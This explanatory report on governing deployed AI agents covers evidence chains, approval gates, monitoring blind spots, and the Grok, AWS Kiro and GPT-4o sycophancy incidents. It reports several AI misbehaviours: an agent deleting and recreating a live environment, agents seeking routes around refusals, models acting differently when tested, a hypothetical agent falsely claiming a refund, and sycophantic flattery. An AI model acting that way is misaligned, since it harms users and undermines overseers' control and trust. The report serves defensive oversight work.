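# Joining configuration checks, approvals, behavioural tests and health monitoring into one chain of evidence for deployed AI agents

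## What the four kinds of check show and what joins them together

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and check them in four ways. A structural check inspects the configuration without running the agent. An approval chain records who authorised what, and on what evidence. A behavioural test runs the agent on chosen tasks, and health monitoring measures it in live use. Different teams often carry out these checks on different dates, and sometimes on different versions, so four good results can describe four slightly different systems. An evidence chain is a set of linked records showing that all the results concern one deployment and support a stated claim about it.

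### From the model to the deployment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so that the system can plan, act, observe and repeat. It may also hold certain actions until a person approves them. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and other services. Two companies can therefore run very different agents on the same model.

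An agent's test score depends on the scaffold, tasks and grading as well as the model. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes how the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark until a researcher found faults in the grading and tasks. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Because these changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much the scaffold alone contributed.

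Security flaws can arise from the way a model is connected to tools and data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Testing the model without a mailbox attached would have missed this flaw, because the model would have had no data to leak.

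An organisation therefore has to check a deployment identity, which is the exact combination of model, instructions, surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment and owner in place at a given time. Changing any one of these can make earlier evidence irrelevant. For example, if someone raises the limit on the credential an agent uses for payments, the model behaves as before, but its mistakes can cost more.

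### Four checks on a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. Its policy is to verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100, and pass larger claims to a supervisor.

The structural check covers the agent's owner, model version, instructions, tools, permissions and required controls. The shop runs it before release and whenever the configuration changes, and gets a pass or fail for each item. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI across a company, gives a fair idea of what the underlying inventory should hold: which AI systems exist, who owns them, what data they use and what policies constrain them. For agents, it adds controls such as lists of permitted tools, transaction limits and rollback procedures. The structural check doesn't show how the agent behaves. An inspector who reads only the shop's policy file will also miss the agent's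 effective permission, which is what the payment credential actually lets it do. The result also soon goes out of date. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, points out that one agent task can run for hours or days across several services without anyone re-checking its credentials, so what an agent was allowed to do at enrolment is weak evidence that it is still behaving as specified.

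An approval records a decision, who made it and when. For example, the head of customer support signs off the release after reading a test report, and a supervisor approves each refund above $100. The record cannot show that the test report was accurate, or what the agent did afterwards. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, warns that approval gates placed too early may give little control over the actions an agent generates later. If a supervisor approves the agent's plan before the agent has looked up the amount, the supervisor does not know how large the refund will be.

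Anthropic outlines a behavioural test in which an agent handles a frustrated customer and several graders judge the attempt. Some check that the final records show the ticket resolved and the refund processed. Others check that the agent made the required tool calls to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and relied on the actual policy. One success is weak evidence because agents vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

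The shop can run such tests before release and after every change, and the result is a pass rate on a known set of tasks. The tests cover only situations that someone thought to write a task for. Anthropic lists false confidence as a weakness of automated tests that don't match real usage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, adds that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use.

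Health monitoring starts at release and runs continuously. Rao and colleagues sort it into six kinds, which cover whether a system still works as intended, keeps up its service, is transparent to its users, resists attack, complies with the rules and benefits people at large. For the refund agent, the shop would mostly track errors, delays, tool use, refund totals and complaints, and watch for trends and alerts. Monitoring is reactive, so customers may encounter a fault before the shop does, and live conversations have no reference answers to check against. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee, a Salesforce engineer, imagines an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund. The customer leaves satisfied and the monitoring shows no obvious errors, but the agent never called the refund tool and the invoice is still open. The example is hypothetical and comes from a vendor,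 but the failure is plausible, and comparing the conversation with the billing record would reveal it.

### The links of an evidence chain

Putting the four results in one folder does not join them. Each record needs five things, shown here for the refund agent:

- The same deployment identity as the other records: this model version, these instructions, this refund tool, this payment credential, this owner.
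- A stated claim: "The agent refunds at most $100, and only after verifying the customer's identity."
- The date on which someone collected the evidence.
- A named decision-maker, here the head of customer support, who accepted the evidence as good enough.
- An invalidation rule: a change of model, instructions, refund tool, credential or policy cancels the evidence until the shop has repeated the relevant checks.

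The invalidation rule is probably the easiest to leave out, because its absence causes no visible problem on the day of release. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that the rule must specify which changes cancel earlier claims, which warning signals count, and how much of the checking to repeat. Otherwise, monitoring can detect a change but can't establish whether the old approval still applies. Their hypothetical medical example is the claim that an agent gives medication advice based only on data less than an hour old. That claim lapses when the data tool's format changes or when the policy on how recent the data must be changes.

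Organisations can keep these links in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, or in a single record for each agent, such as the Agent Reliability Profile proposed for banks.

Two cryptographic tools make the links easier to verify. A hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, is a short string of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, almost any change gives a different one, and with a modern hash nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If the test report and the structural check carry the same hash for the agent's instructions, they concern the same instructions. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the code came from that secret key and that the document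 hasn't changed since. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes receipts for single actions, signed by both the agent and a separate governance service. Neither tool establishes that a document is true, so a false test report can still carry a valid signature.

### Five ways the chain breaks

The refund agent can fail with all four checks in place, in any of these ways:

- Evidence about a different version: the tests ran on Monday's instructions, and the shop released Thursday's.
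- A failure no check covers: a customer gets two $90 refunds for one $90 order, and every check looks at refunds one at a time.
- A control declared but not in force: the policy requires a supervisor above $100, but the payment credential accepts any amount.
- Evidence seen but not acted on: complaints about missing refunds triple, the support team logs them, and nobody pauses the agent.
- Evidence that has expired: the agent passed in March, the payment provider changed its refund tool in June, and nobody repeated the tests.

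Version mix-ups happen even to people who are watching for them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested language models as judges of whether an agent's proposed action was dangerous. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 by a general name instead of a dated version, and in 50 of 112 batches the service supplied Claude Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field, recorded with every call, that named the model supplied. An older set of verdicts in the same study lacks that field, so it cannot be checked this way. An organisation that rents its model over the internet similarly depends on the version name the provider returns, because it cannot hash the model itself.

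These failures need different remedies. Comparing hashes and dates exposes a wrong version or an expired test with little effort. Somebody has to try a control to find out whether it is in force, for instance by requesting a $101 refund through a safe test account with the same permissions. Ignored complaints require a threshold and a named person with the authority to stop the agent. Better record-keeping doesn't help with a failure that no check covers, because every link in the chain of evidence can be intact while the fault goes undetected.

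### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

If three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 faulty refunds, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so on average one faulty refund gets through. This multiplication is a large part of the appeal of layered protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion times.

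Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 faults are invisible to all three checks. Each check still misses 100 faults, or 10%, made up of the 50 hidden ones and 50 of the other 950 (about 5.3% of them). All three checks together miss 50 + 950 × 0.053³, or about 50.14 faults. The joint miss rate is about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent checks.

In general, if a share *s* of failures is invisible to every check and each check misses a share *q* of the rest, then *k* checks jointly miss

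*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*k*.

Adding checks shrinks only the second term, so a fourth check of the same kind would lower the joint rate only from 5.014% to 5.001%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) takes this model from reliability engineering and applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In reliability engineering, the "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, which is one half in the refund example. The model is a simplification, because checks with nothing in common may still miss the same hard cases.

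Yang's measurements are close to the invented numbers. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, which in the formula above corresponds to a shared blind spot of just under 5%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when paired with one judge, about what independent misses would produce. Extending the rules for cloud systems cut their own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A check's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. These results hold for actions written in advance, with no attacker adapting to the checks. On one set of cases outside the rules' intended domain, the rules missed more than half.

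Shared blind spots often start in the specification. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. On a million random inputs, 48 programs produced 429 cases in which two or more failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of those failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Combining different programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted on the answer.

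In the refund policy, "at most $100" could mean per order or per customer. If the test author, the inspector and the supervisor all misread it the same way, all three checks pass despite the error. Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same data. If the test grader, the monitoring dashboard and the approver's report all treat the refund tool's "success" message as proof of payment, they all miss a payment that the bank later rejects. Basing one of these checks on the bank statement instead would probably help more than adding another check that uses the same log.

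### How far research covers the joins

Mirto and colleagues set out to map how researchers validate agents. They searched five databases, screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers from 2019 to March 2026. In their account, agents depart from the assumptions of classical software testing in five ways:

| Mismatch | Assumption in classical testing | What can happen with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
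| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | One complaint leads to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next |
| Decomposition | Evidence about the parts, plus limited integration tests, supports claims about the whole | The identity tool and the refund tool both work, but the agent calls them in the wrong order |
| Specification | Requirements are explicit and checkable | "Escalate when appropriate" has no exact meaning |
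| Environment | A stable test setting can stand in for real conditions | Customers, fraud and the payment service keep changing |
| Temporal | Correctness is settled before release | Stored memories of past cases alter later decisions |

Several of these problems long predate language models. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers of distributed software and of systems that control physical machines had already dealt with unpredictable timing and changing surroundings.

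Each paper was counted once, under its main subject. Behaviour was the most common, with 105 papers, 97 of which contributed benchmarks or similar scored tests. Only 14 papers dealt mainly with validity over time, the subject that includes invalidation rules. The imbalance is recent. Of the 53 papers published before 2025, 14 were mainly about behaviour and seven about validity over time, compared with 91 and seven of the 209 published since. Because the first period covers six years and the second only fifteen months, research on validity over time has also sped up, but much less than research on behaviour.

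On joining the checks, the review concludes that "what remains missing is integration." It says most papers on monitoring describe a local safeguard without connecting requirements, simulation, live evidence and records fit for an audit. This is an interpretation of the literature, not a count. The nearest count is that six of the 35 papers mainly on regulation and audit contributed a way to monitor a running agent.

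One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody double-checked a sample of the rejected papers. A second reviewer also classified the 262 that remained, and the two agreed on the main subject of 86% of them. The study counted papers without judging their quality, so the totals of 105 papers on behaviour and 14 on validity over time don't show how well the methods in either area work. Validity over time was the smallest category, or tied for smallest, under every alternative count of main subjects in the study, which makes that finding fairly solid. The finding on integration may become outdated sooner, since proposals such as *AGL-1* and *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* appeared after the search window closed.

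## Two production changes made without a second approval: Grok's instructions and an AWS environment

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can tag it in a post to get a public reply. Its behaviour depends heavily on a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that software places before each user's message. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change Grok's answers almost immediately, without retraining the model.

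### Grok's instructions in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

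xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The company named nobody and didn't explain how the change got past review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the person found a hole in the process or simply held a credential that made the process optional.

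About three months earlier, in February, another change to Grok's prompt had gone live without the approval it should have had. It briefly kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. In a post quoted by the programmer Willison, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

Two changes in July 2025 tested the remedies. In the first, an official change made around 6 July, xAI edited the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that when users complained that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI pointed to the new lines as the likely reason, which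 he could do because the prompt was public. The New York Times put a set of questions to Grok under different versions of the prompt. By 11 July the updates had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*.

xAI said the other change was an accident. At about 11 PM on 7 July, the company updated code upstream of Grok, and the update added a set of retired instructions to its prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's finding that a few of the added lines caused the behaviour, including instructions to reply "just like a human" and to reflect the tone of the post. The update was live for 16 hours.

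Willison couldn't find another of the blamed lines, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, in the history of the published prompts. Anyone who relied on GitHub would have read a different prompt from the one the model received. Even an accurate copy would not have shown everything that influenced Grok's answers. The Decoder cites April tests in which Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had softened, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged.

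Monitoring was slow to stop the bad replies. According to xAI's July statement, reproduced at length on the web page *Groks instructies*, staff noticed them on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. In the same statement, xAI said it normally tests each new model on its own, then again when connected to Grok's prompt and tools. It didn't say whether anyone had run those tests on the upstream code change, which involved no new model.

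Some doubt remains about the cause because the official edit and the accidental one were live at the same time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists the official edit as the step before the antisemitic posts. xAI based its explanation on its own experiments with the instructions, which outsiders could not repeat on the live system. The company afterwards deleted the added instructions, replayed simulated versions of the posts that had triggered Grok's behaviour, and added monitoring tools and pre-release steps. In its risk framework that December, xAI (2025) cited its monitoring of Grok on X as an example of reducing risks in real time.

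### How a release system can refuse an unapproved configuration

Publishing a prompt and watching the replies both leave the live system free to run text that nobody approved. A release system can close that gap with the hashes and signatures described earlier. It would work like this:

1. The build system gathers everything that shapes the agent's behaviour into one bundle: the instructions, the model version, the tools, the permissions and the code that assembles the final prompt. It computes a hash of the bundle.
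2. Testers run their tests on that bundle and store the hash with the results.
3. A reviewer who didn't write the change reads it and the results, then signs a short record containing the hash, the date and an expiry date.
4. When someone requests a release, the release system recomputes the hash from the files it is about to install. It installs them only if the hash matches a signed record that is still in force.
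5. Only the release system holds the credential for changing the live service, so nobody can copy a file there directly.
6. While the agent runs, the service hashes the fixed part of each prompt just before the prompt reaches the model. If that hash isn't on the approved list, the service stops or returns to the last approved version.

The May change would probably have failed at step 4, because no signed record would contain the hash of the altered bundle. Step 5 matters just as much, because an employee who can write directly to the live service can bypass the check.

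The July accident is harder to catch. If a release system had hashed only the prompt file, the hash might well have matched, because the upstream code added the old instructions later. The bundle therefore has to include that code. A change to the code would then have needed its own tests and signature, and the check in step 6 would have caught the extra text even if the reviewer missed it. Because users' posts differ every time, step 6 can cover only the fixed text and would miss a hostile instruction inside a post.

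xAI called the old instructions deprecated, so they had presumably been in official use. A release system that accepts every hash ever approved would accept them again. A version's approval therefore has to lapse when a newer version replaces it, though perhaps one or two earlier versions could stay approved for quick rollback.

None of this stops a bad change that has the right signatures. The official July edit would have gone through, because a matching hash shows only that someone accepted the text. Anyone who can edit the approved list, use the signing key or switch off the check, such as an administrator, can also release anything. An organisation can require two people for each of those actions, send an alert to a team outside the administrator's control, and keep the record in a tamper-evident log. Two people could still collude, but it would be much harder for one person to make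 such a change alone.

In an emergency, an engineer should be able to stop an agent that is posting abuse without anyone's approval. Releasing replacement instructions should still require a second person's approval, because a tired engineer in a hurry is quite likely to make another mistake.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

The other case concerns Kiro, an AI coding agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers couldn't use a system for 13 hours. The newspaper also found that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and had given the tools the same permissions. The engineers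 hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and called this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy.

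Both accounts describe an interruption in December and an engineer with too much access, so they conflict less than the headlines did. Amazon's list of new safeguards starts with mandatory peer review for production access. The evidence for the disputed details is weaker. The deletion and the 13-hour duration come from unnamed sources, and Amazon's rebuttal gives no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson said it had happened elsewhere in the company.

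Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But that doesn't show whether a person would have chosen to, and an experienced engineer fixing a fault in a live system will usually try something smaller first. Amazon, which sells Kiro, said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

The argument over AI or user error also runs together three things that an organisation has to check separately:

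| | Meaning | In December 2025 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended permission | What policy allows the engineer and the agent to do | Narrower than the role in force, by Amazon's account | Read the policy |
| Effective permission | What the credentials really allow | Enough to interrupt Cost Explorer, and by the newspaper's account to delete its environment | Try the action in a safe copy that uses the same role |
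| Required approval | Whose consent an action needs before it runs | No second person's, by the newspaper's account | Try the action without consent and see whether anything blocks it |

A gap between the first two rows is fairly easy to find. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential can also write. In their scheme, software compares the documents with the deployed settings and records the conflict, and a later test establishes what the credential can access. If AWS had run such a comparison on this role, it could have found the excess permission before anyone gave the role to an agent.

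Amazon also defended Kiro by saying that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action". That request goes to the engineer running the agent, so it can't supply a second person's approval. Kiro's *Autopilot* page, from its 2026 documentation, describes a different default, in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking for approval at each step. That page covers a later version, and defaults differ between Kiro products, so it doesn't show what the engineer saw in December.

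Kiro's *Privacy and security* page says that Autopilot and the more cautious Supervised mode give the agent the same capabilities and differ only in how the user reviews its work. Another copy of the page warns that Supervised mode is "not a security control". Users can also turn off the approval prompts with a trust-all command, which Kiro advises against in production.

Kiro's newer permission rules come closer to real enforcement. According to Kiro's *Permissions* page, a rule can deny an action, make Kiro ask the user first, or allow it, and the strictest matching rule applies. The product always blocks the agent from writing to its own permission files, so the agent can't widen its access by editing them. But the rules limit only what Kiro attempts, so if the engineer's cloud role is too broad, any other program using that role can still take the actions they block.

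### Would peer review have prevented it?

Whether peer review would have stopped the deletion depends on what the colleague reviews. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's request for access. The colleague would then be agreeing to a repair before knowing that it involved deleting anything. A colleague who reviews the command itself, and sees the word "delete" next to the name of a live environment, is much more likely to stop it. Amazon's statement doesn't make clear which kind of review it introduced.

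The review also has to be unavoidable. AWS recommends a pattern to its customers in which a workflow pauses before a sensitive step and sends a one-off token to an approval application. The reviewer decides in that application, which holds the credentials and tells the workflow to continue or stop. The pattern works only if the agent's own role can't perform the step by another route. Permission Protocol, which sells approval software and cites no inside knowledge of AWS, makes much the same criticism of the Kiro case. It argues that AWS had implemented the two-person rule as a permission, which an agent can inherit from its operator, when it should have been a gate in the release process. This argument fits what the Financial Times reported.

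Narrowing the role's permissions would have been a stronger fix for this incident than peer review, because the deletion would have failed even if nobody was paying attention. Peer review is more useful for risky actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, where removing the permission would make the agent useless.

Reviewers can also share the author's mistake. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours (Fortune, 2026). Internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had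 drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who checked the plan against the same wiki would have approved it. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

Asking the same people to approve more changes won't necessarily make them check more carefully. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, only 48% always checked it before committing it. In its security advice, AWS suggests that automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes and that human approval should go to the riskier ones. This seems sensible, provided that changes are correctly sorted by risk.

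### Measuring whether reviewers really review

Reflexive approval means accepting proposals out of habit, without examining them. The resulting record looks perfect because every action has a name and a time beside it. In Hsu and colleagues' system of autonomy tiers, an agent counts as supervised action by action only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they class the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings require.

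Three of their measures come straight from the log:

- Time to approve. If a reviewer accepts a ten-page change in four seconds, nobody has read it. A long delay proves less, because the reviewer may have been at lunch.
- Edit rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer changes before accepting.
- Rejection rate, the share that the reviewer turns down.

The last two are hard to interpret on their own. A rejection rate of 1% could come from a careless reviewer or a very good agent. It helps to compare reviewers who see similar proposals, or to follow one reviewer over several months, but the log still doesn't show how many of the proposals were bad.

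Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest a more direct test. The organisation occasionally inserts a proposal that is materially wrong but harmless, such as a change that names the wrong test server. The system intercepts every such proposal, so a mistaken approval has no effect. The organisation knows these proposals are wrong, so it can calculate what share of them reviewers catch.

Suppose reviewers catch 18 out of 20 harmful proposals. The catch rate is 90%, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty, and the usual exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were about 68%, reviewers would catch 18 or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 99%, they would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For an agent that makes 50 harmful proposals a year, reviewers might miss anywhere from about one to about 16 of them.

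With 180 caught out of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. A small test is even worse at detecting a decline. If reviewers catch ten out of ten in January and eight out of ten in June, the drop could be chance, because two misses placed at random among the 20 trials would both land in June about 24% of the time (45 of the 190 possible pairs). To detect habituation within a few months, an organisation needs many more test proposals or has to pool results across teams.

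These figures are reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers can't recognise them as planted. Obvious errors would inflate the catch rate. Regular tests may also keep reviewers alert, which is a benefit, but the catch rate would then be a poor guide to how well an untested team reviews changes.

In June 2026, news sites reported that Amazon itself thought human review was failing. CXM (2026), in an article dated 22 June, and The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* both credit the same interview, which Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, gave to the technology site The Register. Brandwine was milder than The Next Web's headline, saying that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He expected people who repeatedly approve agents'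 actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to nurses who stop reacting to alarms after weeks of false ones.

This is the judgement of an experienced engineer, and neither article reports any measurements to support it. Hsu and colleagues cite older research on automation that is consistent with this view, including studies of drivers who have to take over from a self-driving system. The Next Web added that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but the statements it quotes are mostly about other things. Google's statement was about the speed of cyber defence, for instance, and IBM's was about who is responsible when AI goes wrong.

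Brandwine's remarks also bear on the December interruption, though he wasn't speaking about it. He described agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. An agent told that it lacks permission looks for another way to do the same thing, he said, and explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works much better. His account makes Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" less convincing, since ordinary tools don't search for a way around a refusal.

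He said that every agent at Amazon now has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on an engineer's behalf. Each agent also has a maximum set of privileges, fixed bans on destructive actions, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Separate identities would correct the arrangement the Financial Times described, in which the tool took on the engineer's permissions. None of this rules out peer review for rare and risky changes, since Brandwine's complaint was about people who have to approve one action after another.

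### An agent that mostly reads

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a different division of work on the team that runs Kiro's own servers. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher starts a new agent session. The agent searches logs and past cases through read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, then posts a diagnosis with a link to the query behind each claim. An engineer reads it and decides what to do. In one case, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted its diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

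Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The other 3.1% do something else, such as writing to a ticket, and he says these "can be gated". The percentage is a weak measure of safety, because a single call can delete an environment. The agent's read-only access is much better protection. If the agent tried to delete and recreate a server, as in Brandwine's example, AWS would reject the command, provided the role is as narrow as its name suggests.

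The engineer can start approving out of habit, as with any other approval. The agent delivers a finished argument in the middle of the night, and the engineer may need to type only one sentence in reply. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of stored corrections across thousands of completed runs, so engineers do sometimes disagree with the agent. But a correction doesn't necessarily mean that an engineer caught a wrong diagnosis in time, and nobody can calculate the share of wrong diagnoses caught without knowing how many there were.

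The agent's instructions can change too. Each correction an engineer makes goes into every later session, and Somarouthu admits that the software collecting these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. As with Grok, but on a smaller scale, stray text can become a standing instruction without anyone approving it. Engineers now review the playbooks the agent drafts for new kinds of incident, as they would review code. The team is also starting to let the agent draft repairs, which a human must review before they take effect.

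Somarouthu works on the product he describes, and Kiro published the article on its own blog, so it is best read as a description of a design, with some encouraging figures. The design is still safer than the one the Financial Times described, in which a careless reviewer could let a deletion through. The worst immediate result of the design Somarouthu describes should be a wrong diagnosis that an engineer acts on.

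## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

OpenAI put its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, through a full round of tests, and people at the company weighed the results before releasing it. In the Grok and AWS cases, by contrast, a change reached a live system without a second person's approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were skewed towards pleasing users even when that was bad for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

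### The checks and their power to stop a launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on each candidate model:

| Check | What it measured | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI describes them only as a proxy for usefulness |
| Expert hands-on testing ("vibe checks") | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave | No, managers could overrule it |
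| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Small A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | OpenAI names no blocking threshold, but good results carried this launch |

A bad enough result on a blocking test stops a release, while advisory tests only inform the decision. OpenAI used even some of its safety evaluations, those for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. Sycophantic answers usually involve no malicious user or forbidden content, so the blocking tests were unlikely to detect them.

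### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version first, overnight, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

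A more gradual release would have exposed fewer people before the complaints arrived. But it might not have stopped the update, because the measurements OpenAI would have used to decide whether to continue looked good.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company went back to a March version, known internally as GG, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. GG was also sycophantic, though users had complained less about it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it presumably had no score to show that GG was safe to return to.

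### Why changes that looked good separately failed together

OpenAI builds an update by training an existing model further. In the last stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model.

The April update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

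An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward signal rates an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and each of four changes shifts the scores one point towards flattery. With any one change, the honest answer still scores two points higher, so training still favours it, and a test of that change alone would find an honest model. With all four, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

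Four changes can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten changes can form 1,013. But a company needs to test only the combination it plans to release. If that combination fails, staff can remove the changes one at a time to look for the cause.

OpenAI tested the combined model, so failing to test the changes together is only part of the explanation. None of the tests measured sycophancy directly. In the invented example, a graded sycophancy score would have shown that a single change cut the honest answer's lead from three points to two, well before the combined model failed.

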